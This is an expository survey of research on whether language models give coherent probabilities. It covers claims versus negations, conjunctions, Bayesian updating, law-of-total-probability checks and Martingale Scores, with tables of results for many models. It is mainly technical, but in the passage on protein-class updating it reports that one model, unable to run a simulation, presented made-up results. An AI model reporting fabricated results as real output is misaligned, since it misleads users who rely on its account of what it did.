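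Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that this holds for texts of any length and any fixed order of tokens. Two models that learned the true distribution of texts would therefore assign the same probability to any given text, even if one learned to read forward and the other backward.

To measure how far trained models depart from this, Luo and colleagues trained 27 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. They trained one copy for each combination of three sizes, three random starting points and three token orders (forward, backward and shuffled). The forward and backward models agreed closely on which texts were more predictable, with correlations above 0.99. But the forward models consistently gave the texts slightly higher probabilities, and the gap grew with model size. The models trained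 on shuffled text did much worse than either. The researchers traced the differences to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens, because it favored some positions over others.

These disagreements are between separately trained models, each of which defines a single distribution over texts. Even if the models agreed perfectly, their answers about claims could be incoherent. A question and its negation begin different texts, so their answers can conflict, as the two answers about the dog did in the previous section. A perfect model of human writing would reproduce people's answers to both questions, including any contradictions between them.

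### Jev and two readouts of Qwen

Jev, a model that TypeSafe released in September 2026, takes a document and a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question and returns probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe describes the training as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions and has not published the architecture. Later that month, Li and colleagues compared Jev with two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B, with Qwen's step-by-step reasoning turned off.

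They used 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applied. In 100 items, the question was whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. In the other 60, it was whether passages from a medical paper supported a positive, negative or inconclusive answer to a research question. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it didn't, and whether one of the other two did, which produced 480 pairs of a claim and its negation. Finally, they asked which of the three labels applied.

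| Claim and negation | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average total | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Qwen's first-token readout rejected both the claim and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, while its verbalized readout more often accepted both. Both readouts used the same model and questions, so much of the incoherence depends on the readout. The verbalized pairs had sums more than 0.1 away from 1 less often than Jev's, but their errors were larger. Qwen's tendency to answer 0.95 or 0.05 probably explains this, because two such numbers add up to exactly 1, 0.1 or 1.9.

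Random variation accounts for little of this incoherence. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice, and the two answers differed by 0.012 on average. A coherent model with that much noise would have an average violation of about 0.013, a fifth of Jev's 0.064. Averaging each pair of answers lowered Jev's violation only to 0.063. For Qwen's first-token readout, repeating 20 items gave an estimated noise contribution of about 0.006, compared with a violation of 0.293.

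Differences in confidence didn't explain the gap either. A model that answers close to 0 or 1 has less room to miss a total of 1, but on the 253 pairs where Jev gave the claim nearly the same probability as Qwen's first-token readout did, Jev's violation was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257. Double negatives such as "not contradiction" also didn't explain the gap. Without the two labels that produce them, the violations were 0.057 for Jev and 0.385 for Qwen.

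The experiment did not control for rewording. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" mean the same thing here, but Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.060 on average, so its negation errors may be partly due to a general sensitivity to wording.

Jev did worse when there were three possibilities. Its separate yes-or-no probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. The multiple-choice format always gives a total of 1, but its probability for a label differed from the yes-or-no probability by 0.091 on average. Rescaling the yes-or-no answers to add up to 1 didn't bring the formats closer. A program that asks about options one at a time therefore can't treat Jev's answers as a distribution, or safely reuse a threshold chosen for the multiple-choice format.

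Jev's negation violations were largest when its confidence was low. They averaged 0.142 when its probability for the claim was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when that probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Qwen's first-token violations stayed between 0.27 and 0.33 at every level of confidence, so high confidence did not indicate coherent answers.

Jev's answers were informative as well as coherent. Its most probable label matched the reference answer on 63.8% of items, compared with 56.3% for Qwen's first-token readout. These results cover one version of Jev and one language model tested without reasoning, so they don't show that specialized models are more coherent in general.

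### Human-like errors and the Bayesian sampler

People also tend to give three or more exhaustive possibilities a total above 1. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for such human patterns in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of LLaMA 2. They asked for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and of their combinations. They then combined the answers into sums that equal zero for any coherent set of probabilities. Two of these were:

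- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

When psychologists test people this way, sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, like the first, average close to zero. Sums with one extra plus term, like the second, are positive, and sums with two extra plus terms are about twice as high. All four models showed the same pattern, though the larger models' sums were closer to zero. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated each question five times at temperature 1, the answers also varied as people's do, most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1.

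The Bayesian sampler, a model of human judgment from 2020, can explain both patterns. It assumes that a person has a coherent underlying probability θ but can't read it directly. The person imagines N cases, counts how many include the event, and combines the count with a prior that favors middling probabilities. If the prior has strength β, the average judgment is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, the average judgment is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A" and 0.7 for "A or B", which are coherent because 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The average judgments are then 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66, so the second sum is 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.10. Each judgment includes an extra 0.1, which cancels only when the sum has as many plus terms as minus terms. The variance of the judgments is Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)², which is 0.02 when θ is 0.5 and 0.007 when θ is 0.1.

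A rival theory, that people misread some of their imagined cases at random, predicts the same patterns, and the language models' answers didn't distinguish the two. Zhu and Griffiths preferred the sampler because of a mathematical argument that predicting the next word amounts to Bayesian inference about the process that produced the text. The argument assumes that word order doesn't matter, which they concede may be false for tokens. The sums are weak evidence on their own, because a model that answered 0.5 to every question would produce the same pattern.

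Jev's averages provide another test. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item, so coherent answers must average 1/3 for "X" and 2/3 for both "not X" and "either Y or Z". The last column below uses the sampler's formula with β/(N + 2β) set to 0.14, the value that reproduces Jev's total of 1.14 for the three labels.

| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Bayesian sampler |
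|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.380 |
| Is it not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.620 |
| Is it either Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | 0.620 |

The formula fits Jev's answers to "either Y or Z" almost exactly but fails on "not X". The sampler moves the probabilities of a claim and its negation toward 0.5 by equal amounts, so they should add up to 1 on average, but Jev's add up to 1.054. The formula doesn't fit Qwen's first-token readout at all, because that readout underrates all three kinds of claim. So even if the Bayesian sampler explains the incoherence of GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, it is not a general account of incoherence in language models.

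### Results that depend on the test

Freedman and Toni found that seven models, including several small open-weight ones and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, often gave incoherent probabilities. They wrote a negation, a more specific version and a more general version of each of 517 uncertain claims, and averaged five probabilities that the model stated for each sentence. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%, but the sum was off by more than 10 percentage points in 72% of cases, averaged over the models. This happened in 53% of cases for GPT-4o mini and 59% for GPT-4o. Telling the models to think step by step made almost no difference.

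The models gave the more specific claim a lower probability than the original in only 58% of cases. This figure overstates their incoherence, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as errors. Equal probabilities are coherent, and a forecaster who uses round numbers will often produce them. The negation results don't have this problem.

GPT-5 did far better in a comparison with people. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) used 78 questions about how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states or combinations of states. Psychologists had given these questions to Americans before the 2020 presidential election. GPT-5 answered them 553 times, each time in the role of a person with the age, gender, education and home state of one of the human participants.

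| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1 of the two candidates' total in a state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| "A and B" judged more likely than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" judged less likely than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

The first row overstates GPT-5's advantage. The prompt always included its seven most recent answers, and the questions about single states came first, in a block of six. When GPT-5 estimated Biden's chances in Ohio after Trump's, it could see the earlier number and subtract. The people also saw related questions in the same block, but they made large errors. The result shows that GPT-5 can keep complementary answers consistent when it can see them, but it is much weaker evidence of consistency across separate conversations.

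The conjunction errors show how probabilities can add up to 1 and still be incoherent. For any two states, GPT-5's probabilities for the four possible combinations of winners also added up to almost exactly 1. Suppose it gives Trump 0.60 in Ohio and Biden 0.40, and then gives 0.62 to Trump winning both Ohio and Missouri, 0.02 to Trump winning only Ohio, 0.33 to Trump winning only Missouri, and 0.03 to Biden winning both. Both sets of numbers add up to 1, but the second implies that Trump's chance in Ohio is 0.64 rather than 0.60.

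The average sizes of GPT-5's conjunction and disjunction errors were also strongly correlated across the 553 runs (0.97, compared with 0.03 for people). Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 resembles an early model of human judgment based on the mathematics of quantum theory. A simpler explanation may be that GPT-5 gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. "A or B" is the negation of "neither A nor B", so GPT-5 could then judge "A or B" less likely than A only if it judged "neither A nor B" more likely than "not A". Every disjunction error would therefore have a matching conjunction error of the same size. Knowledge of the 2020 result doesn't explain the low error rates, because GPT-5 made even fewer errors on questions about the 2028 election.

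In a July 2026 test, some newer models made no conjunction errors but did badly on dose-response items, which strengthen the evidence in steps and check that the probability keeps moving in the right direction. For example, a student's chance of passing an exam should rise with each extra week of study. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave five models 50 conjunction items and 96 dose-response items.

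| Model | Conjunction errors | Dose-response reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |

Textbooks and articles have discussed the conjunction error for decades, so models may have learned to avoid it without becoming more coherent in general. But the two columns measure different things, because the probability axioms forbid conjunction errors but not reversals. A coherent forecaster could believe that an extra week of study lowers a student's chances, perhaps through exhaustion, so a reversal is usually poor judgment about evidence rather than incoherence. The reversal rate also treats a drop from 62% to 61% the same as one from 62% to 30%.

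The main part of *OptimismBench* asked 16 models for the probabilities of success and failure in 60 everyday situations. For 14 of the models, the two probabilities added up to an average of 4.2 to 16.6 points more than 100%. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average totals were 5.1 and 7.7 points less than 100%. When the situation included a stated probability, the totals were exactly 100%.

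Cho and Koshiyama call it optimism when a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more than 100%, but the total doesn't depend on which outcome gets the higher number. It is 115% whether a model gives success 80% and failure 35% or the reverse. In their results, most of the models overrate whichever outcome the question mentions, as Jev also does with single labels. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, gave on average about 57% for success and about 56% for failure.

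The size and direction of the error also depend on training after the next-word stage, so next-word prediction alone can't explain the errors that users see. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. This training cut the excess from 16.1 points to 2.1 in Qwen3-8B, but turned a 6.4-point shortfall into an 18.7-point excess in Llama-3.2-3B.

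### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that any system that answers by choosing likely words is inevitably incoherent. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model divides its confidence among three coherent sets of probabilities for them. Its token probabilities match its confidence in each set. For example, if the first set gives A a probability of 30% and has a weight of 0.4, the model writes "30%" with probability 0.4 when asked about A.

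| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second set | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third set | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most likely answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

If the model always writes its most likely answer, it gives the first set's probabilities for A and for B. For "A or B", it answers 30%, because the other two sets agree on that number and together have more weight than the first. If it bet at these probabilities, it would buy $100 tickets on A and B for $70 in total and sell a $100 ticket on "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happens. Picking answers at random is worse, because the model may then give different answers to the same question. A person with the same uncertainty would report the weighted averages, which are coherent.

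The example is valid, and Goldstein accepts that it applies only when the questions come in separate conversations. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers of 30% for A and 40% for B are in its context, so it can add them and answer 70%. The argument also assumes that the token probabilities are consistent across claims. In particular, the probability of "yes" to a claim should equal the probability of "no" to its negation. In Qwen's first-token readout, the two differed by 0.293 on average, so that model's token probabilities were already inconsistent before it generated any text.

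Qwen's verbalized answers lead to the same conclusion. Under the assumption, a model that writes "30%" for A with probability 0.4 would write "70%" for not-A with the same probability, so its most likely answers to the two questions would always add up to 1. Li and colleagues ran Qwen at temperature 0, which selects the most probable token at each step, and its answers still missed that total by 0.122 on average.

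The choice of a single number does not seem to be the main problem. Freedman and Toni instead averaged over the numbers that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini might write. The probabilities of a claim and its negation still added up to more than 10 points above or below 100% in 58% of cases for GPT-4o and 55% for GPT-4o mini, about as often as when they averaged five written answers.

GPT-5 gave consistent negations and made some conjunction errors, which looks more like what Goldstein predicts. But it answered at temperature 1, so the conjunction errors could also come from random sampling if the model was unsure which number to write. That randomness would have made its negations inconsistent too, unless it used its earlier answers. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

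The weakest step in the argument is from "can be incoherent" to "must be incoherent". A next-word predictor doesn't have to spread its probability over several numbers, since it could learn to write "21%" almost every time. Goldstein expects training on text to prevent this, because many different words could plausibly come next, and treats later training as irrelevant. But if a developer trains a model further by rewarding low Brier scores on its written forecasts, the model still produces its answers one token at a time, and its best policy is to write the single number that matches its real probability, because the Brier score is proper.

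The three models with no conjunction errors are evidence against Goldstein's expectation that such failures will be "utterly ordinary", but they don't refute the argument, which requires only that some sets of answers be incoherent. Jev returns a number without writing an answer, so it avoids the step that causes incoherence according to the argument, but its probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels still add up to 1.14.

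## Conditional probabilities and updates on evidence

The tests in the previous section compared probabilities all based on the same information. People also need conditional probabilities when they work out an answer in stages or revise it after learning something new. P(X given z) is the probability of X, supposing z is true.

### Bayes' rule, total probability and the martingale property

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a claim after some evidence arrives. It is simplest in log-odds, where the evidence adds a fixed amount:

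log-odds of X after the evidence = log-odds of X before it + log [P(evidence given X) / P(evidence given not-X)].

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests language models on invented problems, one of which asks whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time, which is a log-odds of −0.85. Careful news sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. If a careful source reports that the plant will stay open, the report has probability 0.15 if the plant will close and 0.85 if it won't. The logarithm of 0.15/0.85 is −1.73, so the log-odds of closure fall to −2.58, a probability of 0.07. The same report from a careless source lowers the log-odds by only 0.20, which gives a probability of 0.26.

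Usually nobody knows which kind of source they are reading. The law of total probability covers this case. If exactly one of several cases z must be true, then

P(X) = Σ (over cases z) P(z) × P(X given z).

In Potash's full problem, three sources report on the plant, and the model's input includes how often their past reports were right. Based on these records, the probability that one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The two products can be added because every world in which the plant closes has either a careful Gazette or a careless one.

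The martingale property applies the same rule to evidence that hasn't arrived yet. Suppose someone is about to find out which kind of source the Gazette is. Their probability of closure has a 0.742 chance of rising to 0.374 and a 0.258 chance of falling to 0.114. The weighted average is 0.307, which is their present probability. In general, a coherent person's expected future probability equals their present one, so someone who expects their probability to rise on average should raise it now.

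A rise and a fall can have different probabilities under this property. Here the rise is almost three times as likely as the fall, but the fall would be almost three times as large. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) applies the property to a patient's risk of disease, which should not tend to keep drifting in one direction after a test result. It calls the property an idealization, because risk estimates from doctors and models only approximate true conditional probabilities.

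### A direct answer that contradicts its parts

Potash also gave models a table of 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line. Technicians had chosen whether to charge each battery slowly or fast, and the table recorded how many batteries kept more than 80% of their capacity.

| Production line | All batteries | Charged slowly | Of those, kept capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 162 | 139 | 110 (79.1%) |
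| Newer | 138 | 57 | 22 (38.6%) |

The task was to find the probability that a battery picked at random from all 300 would keep its capacity if it were given the slow charge regardless of its production line. In the problem, only the production line affected both the technicians' choice of charge and the outcome. The correct method is therefore to weight each line's slow-charge success rate by that line's share of all the batteries, which gives 0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605.

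In separate conversations, DeepSeek V4-Pro gave both shares and both success rates correctly. But when Potash asked for the answer directly, its output was 0.6735, or 132/196, which is the success rate among the batteries that technicians actually charged slowly. About 71% of those came from the older line, whose batteries did much better with slow charging, so this answer weights the older line at 0.71 instead of 0.54. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging, answering 0.375 although the shares and success rates it gave implied 0.275.

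These were the only clear failures on the battery problems. They show that someone who doesn't know the right answer can still find an error by comparing a direct answer with its parts. The parts were correct in both cases, but they aren't always.

### Hidden causes and seven models

Most of Potash's problems require the model to infer something the text never states, such as whether a source is careful or which of three faults a pump has. Others concern chains of claims, for example that a publisher is based in a certain building, that it publishes a certain author, and that the author writes about certain subjects. The chains come from HoVer, a fact-checking dataset, with invented names so that models can't answer from memory. Some problems give every probability as a number, and others use only phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful".

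The model answers each question in a separate conversation. With two possible hidden states there are five questions: one for P(X), two for the probabilities of the states, and two for the probability of X given each state. Potash combines the last four answers by the law of total probability. The residual is the log-odds of the direct answer for P(X) minus the log-odds of this combined result, and it is zero if the answers are coherent. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash excluded problems whose true probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and problems in which the hidden state made little difference, because models would pass those too easily.

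A residual can come from conflicting judgments or from answers that change with the wording. To separate the two, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. The variance of the residual across wordings of the same question, averaged over questions, estimates the noise variance σ². Potash then averaged the three residuals for each question, squared each average, and took the mean of the squares. Averaging three residuals leaves noise with variance σ²/3, so Potash subtracted this amount. The square root of the result is the persistent residual.

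Suppose the three wordings give residuals of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on one question and 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4 on another. A test that used only the first wording would find the same incoherence in both. The averages are 0.4 and 0, so averaging over the wordings removes the incoherence on the second question but not on the first. The variances are 0.01 and 0.21, and their mean, σ², is 0.11. Subtracting 0.11/3 from the mean squared average of 0.08 leaves about 0.043, and the square root of that gives a persistent residual of about 0.21.

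| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
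| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

The mean residual is the average size of the gap, regardless of sign, between a model's direct answer and the answer assembled from its parts, measured on 90 problems in one wording. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average gap was within 2 percentage points. These two models did not differ significantly from each other, but both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

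Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual for different reasons. GLM's residuals scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging several answers should remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's residuals stay away from zero on many questions, so averaging won't help with those. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most problems but consistently wrong on a few, which raises its persistent residual because squaring gives large errors more weight. The persistent residuals are estimated from only 83 sets of questions, so their intervals are wide, and Opus's zero may not be better than GPT's 0.08.

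A fixed correction would not remove most of the persistent part, because it varies from problem to problem. Haiku's direct answers were too high on average compared with their parts, and Gemini's were too low. On the HoVer problems, X is true only if every claim in the chain is true, so Haiku's pattern fits the known tendency to overestimate the probability of conjunctions, but Gemini's doesn't.

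The models did well on simpler checks. The probabilities they gave to the hidden states typically added up to within 0.02 of 1, and their mean residuals were at most 0.055 on the source and fault problems that stated every number. Vague language was only part of the difficulty, since Gemini and Haiku had mean residuals of 0.08 and 0.11 on fault problems described in words, but 0.64 and 0.80 on chains of claims described in words.

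### What a large residual reveals about accuracy

Potash's problems have exact answers, so the study could also measure the error of each direct answer. In every model, answers with larger residuals tended to have larger errors, and the rank correlations ranged from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The average error of direct answers with a residual above 0.5 was 2.2 to 4.8 times that of answers with a residual of at most 0.1, although GPT-6.1 Sol had only two residuals above 0.5 and Opus had only four.

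Part of this link is mechanical, because the residual is the distance between two estimates of the same number and so can't exceed the sum of their errors. If the estimates are 1 log-odds unit apart, at least one of them is off by at least 0.5. Differences in difficulty probably add to the correlation. Across all the models, direct answers were off by 0.09 on average when the problem gave every number and by 0.69 when it used only words, and the residuals were generally larger on the word problems. Pooling both kinds of problem would therefore produce some correlation even if the residual didn't predict error within either kind. On the word problems, some of the measured error may just reflect how a model interprets "usually".

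A large residual doesn't show which estimate is wrong. On Gemini's most incoherent problems, the estimate assembled from parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time. For Haiku it was closer only 28% of the time, so replacing its direct answers with assembled ones would usually have made them worse. Over all problems, the assembled estimate beat the direct answer 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. A small residual doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since direct answers with a residual of at most 0.1 were still off by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average.

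Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, but they differ from the others in many other ways. A fairer comparison is between one model's responses to three wordings of the same question, because the difficulty is then the same each time. In this comparison, each model's correlation between reasoning length and residual size was between −0.08 and 0.13, and none was distinguishable from zero. All seven models reasoned to some extent, so this result does not show whether reasoning helps at all.

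### Population estimates built from subgroups

The law of total probability also applies to opinion surveys. Suppose a model estimates that 70% of voters under 45 and 40% of older voters support a policy, and that 40% of voters are under 45. Its estimate for all voters should then be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 52%. If it gives 60% when asked about all voters, its answers are incoherent.

Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* by repeatedly splitting a population in two, asking a model about each subgroup and combining the answers. Inconsistency between the combined estimates and direct estimates for the whole population was widespread, even in frontier models. Estimates built from finer subgroups also often matched human survey data better than direct estimates did, a pattern the researchers call the macro fallacy. They conclude that models contain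 relevant information about subgroups but don't reliably use it when estimating the whole.

That explanation is plausible, but totals can improve without accurate subgroup estimates. If the model in the example had overestimated young voters' support by 15 points and underestimated older voters' by 10, the errors would cancel and the total would be exactly right. *Population Fidelity* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It compared models' estimates for demographic groups with a baseline that gave every group the survey average. The baseline was at least as accurate in 157 of 164 setups, and the models rarely reproduced the differences between groups.

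How the answers are combined also matters. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) had a model play 40 characters, each making one choice, and pooled the choices. The most popular option got 68.5% of them on average, compared with 35.8% when the model estimated the whole distribution directly. Suppose every character has a 40% chance of choosing one option and a 30% chance of choosing each of two others. If the model always picks a character's most likely choice, all 40 pick the same option. By the law of total probability, that option's overall probability should be the average of the characters' probabilities, which is 40%. Pooling single choices preserves this average only if the model draws each choice at random with the right probabilities.

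### Checking updates against Bayes' rule

The tests so far ask models to suppose that something is true. Other studies put evidence in front of a model and measure how far its probabilities move. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared this movement with the one that the model's own probabilities require. In one of their examples, the text says that the writer prefers reading social observers, and the next sentence begins "My favourite author is". They measured three things:

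- how the statement changed the model's odds between "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare", in logarithms
- how probable the model found the statement after a sentence naming Austen as the favorite
- how probable it found the same statement after a sentence naming Shakespeare

By Bayes' rule, evidence should change the log-odds between two hypotheses by the logarithm of the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between these expected changes and the changes observed in a language model, over 6,460 comparisons. It ranged from about 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a 15-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Across five model families, it correlated strongly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.906).

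A high coefficient doesn't mean the updates are the right size. A model that always moved half as far as Bayes' rule requires would still have a coefficient of 1. The slope of observed on expected changes should also be 1, but the reported slopes were between 0.30 and 0.48. At a slope of 0.48, evidence that should quadruple the odds only about doubles them, which moves an even chance to 66% instead of 80%.

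Imran and colleagues don't know why every model under-updated, but suspect it is because the evidence sentences were much less probable than the authors' names. Noise in the expected changes would also flatten the slope, as random error in an explanatory variable does. The test compares passages with the same two sentences in opposite orders. People may write one order more often than the other, so even a perfect predictor of human writing could fail. All the models were pre-trained only and had at most about 15 billion parameters, so the trend with size may not extend to current assistants.

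Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested instruction-tuned models, including some that reason before answering. They first checked ordinary coherence on questions about future events, such as whether a film would get a rating of at least 95%. When they asked related questions in separate chats, more than half of the sets of answers were open to a Dutch book for almost every model and type of violation. When they asked the related questions in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model can fit its next number to its earlier ones when they are in the same chat, as with GPT-5's answers about the election.

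Their tests of updating took place within one context. In an invented world of eight protein classes, each model got a starting probability for every class, the full statistical rules linking classes to measurements, and the results of up to six experiments. It had to update the probabilities and choose the next experiment. Without reasoning, all five models drifted far from the exact Bayesian answer. By the end, the probability they gave the true class was over 30 percentage points lower than that given by a program that followed Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments.

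The three models that supported reasoning came close to the exact answer when it was turned on, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program throughout. A harder version of the problem had no exact formula and needed a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but could not run a simulation, and it reported made-up results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the program.

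They also had models play Twenty Questions, where no outside rule determines how strongly an answer such as "yes, it swims" favors each animal, so they computed the correct update from the model's own probabilities for each answer. Reasoning again helped all three models, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for ten questions. These results fit Potash's, in which the models were nearly perfect when the calculation was stated but had more trouble when they had to supply the numbers themselves.

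### Can a prior predict its own revision?

If a model's beliefs satisfy the martingale property, an observer who knows only its initial probability should not be able to predict the average revision. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test that needs neither correct answers nor likelihoods. They collected a model's probability before and after a step of reasoning on many questions, and fitted the line

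change in probability = M × initial probability + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1 and the constant is −0.05, a belief of 0.9 rises by 0.04 on average and a belief of 0.1 falls by 0.04. He and colleagues call a positive score belief entrenchment, because the reasoning tends to push the model further toward the side it already favored. A score of zero is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient, since a model that raised every probability by 0.1 would also score zero.

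They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model read the reasoning and judged its confidence at each step. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 scores were positive, and the scores averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, no score differed significantly from zero. The three negative scores for lone reasoning came from paper reviews in which the prompt told the model to keep its initial view, which is where entrenchment should have been strongest.

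On the forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. The score therefore gives some indication of reasoning quality, but a positive value doesn't show that a model ignored evidence. The martingale property is about what a person expects according to their own probabilities, while the score averages over what actually happened, and these agree only if the initial probabilities were calibrated.

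Suppose a cautious forecaster gives 0.7 to 100 claims, of which 90 are true, and 0.3 to another 100, of which 10 are true. The forecaster then sees conclusive evidence and correctly moves every probability to 0 or 1. The first group's average rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and the second's falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The slope is 1, far higher than any score in the study, even though every update was correct. An overconfident forecaster who learned the truth would have a negative slope. A positive score can therefore result from overly cautious initial answers as well as from biased reasoning.

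### When noise looks like over-reaction

Researchers can't observe a model's belief directly, and errors in measuring it can look like changes in the belief. Suppose a belief stays at 0.5, but one reading is 0.6 by mistake. The next reading will probably be lower, even though the belief hasn't changed. Readings that are too high tend to be followed by lower ones, and readings that are too low by higher ones, which gives a negative Martingale Score even if the model is perfectly rational.

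Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of this effect in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. If the true beliefs vary across cases with variance V and each reading has independent error with variance σ², a rational agent's measured slope tends toward −σ²/(V + σ²). With a standard deviation of 0.2 for the beliefs and 0.1 for the errors, the slope is −0.01/0.05 = −0.2.

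Their correction uses the reading from one step earlier. The error in the current reading affects both sides of the original regression, raising the starting belief and lowering the change by the same amount. The error in the earlier reading affects neither side, so they divide the covariance between the change and the earlier reading by the covariance between the current and earlier readings. To test this, they simulated a perfectly Bayesian agent 300 times and added errors to its beliefs. The uncorrected slope was −0.035, which would wrongly suggest over-reaction. The corrected slope was 0.002, with a 95% interval that included zero.

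They applied a similar correction to excess movement, which compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. For a rational agent, the squared movement must on average equal the drop in uncertainty, where uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If someone learns how a fair coin landed, their probabilities go from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) or (0, 1). The squared movement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the uncertainty falls from 0.5 to 0. Errors in the readings add 2σ² of apparent movement at each step, so beliefs seem to move more than the evidence justifies. In the simulation, this produced a false excess of 0.024, which the correction reduced to −0.001.

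Akke and colleagues then studied five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as they chose experiments to find the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions. Even after the correction, all the models over-reacted to new data in every dataset where the team measured beliefs. The first results moved their beliefs about three times as far as later ones. A mistaken but confident starting belief could also produce a negative slope. But the models over-reacted just as much when the researchers replaced the chemicals with unrelated words such as "birch" and "bird", which gave them little basis for any starting belief.

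The correction assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Another language model estimated the beliefs by reading the reasoning, and if it made the same error for a few steps in a row, some false over-reaction would remain after the correction. A second measure, based on which experiments the models chose, gave similar results.

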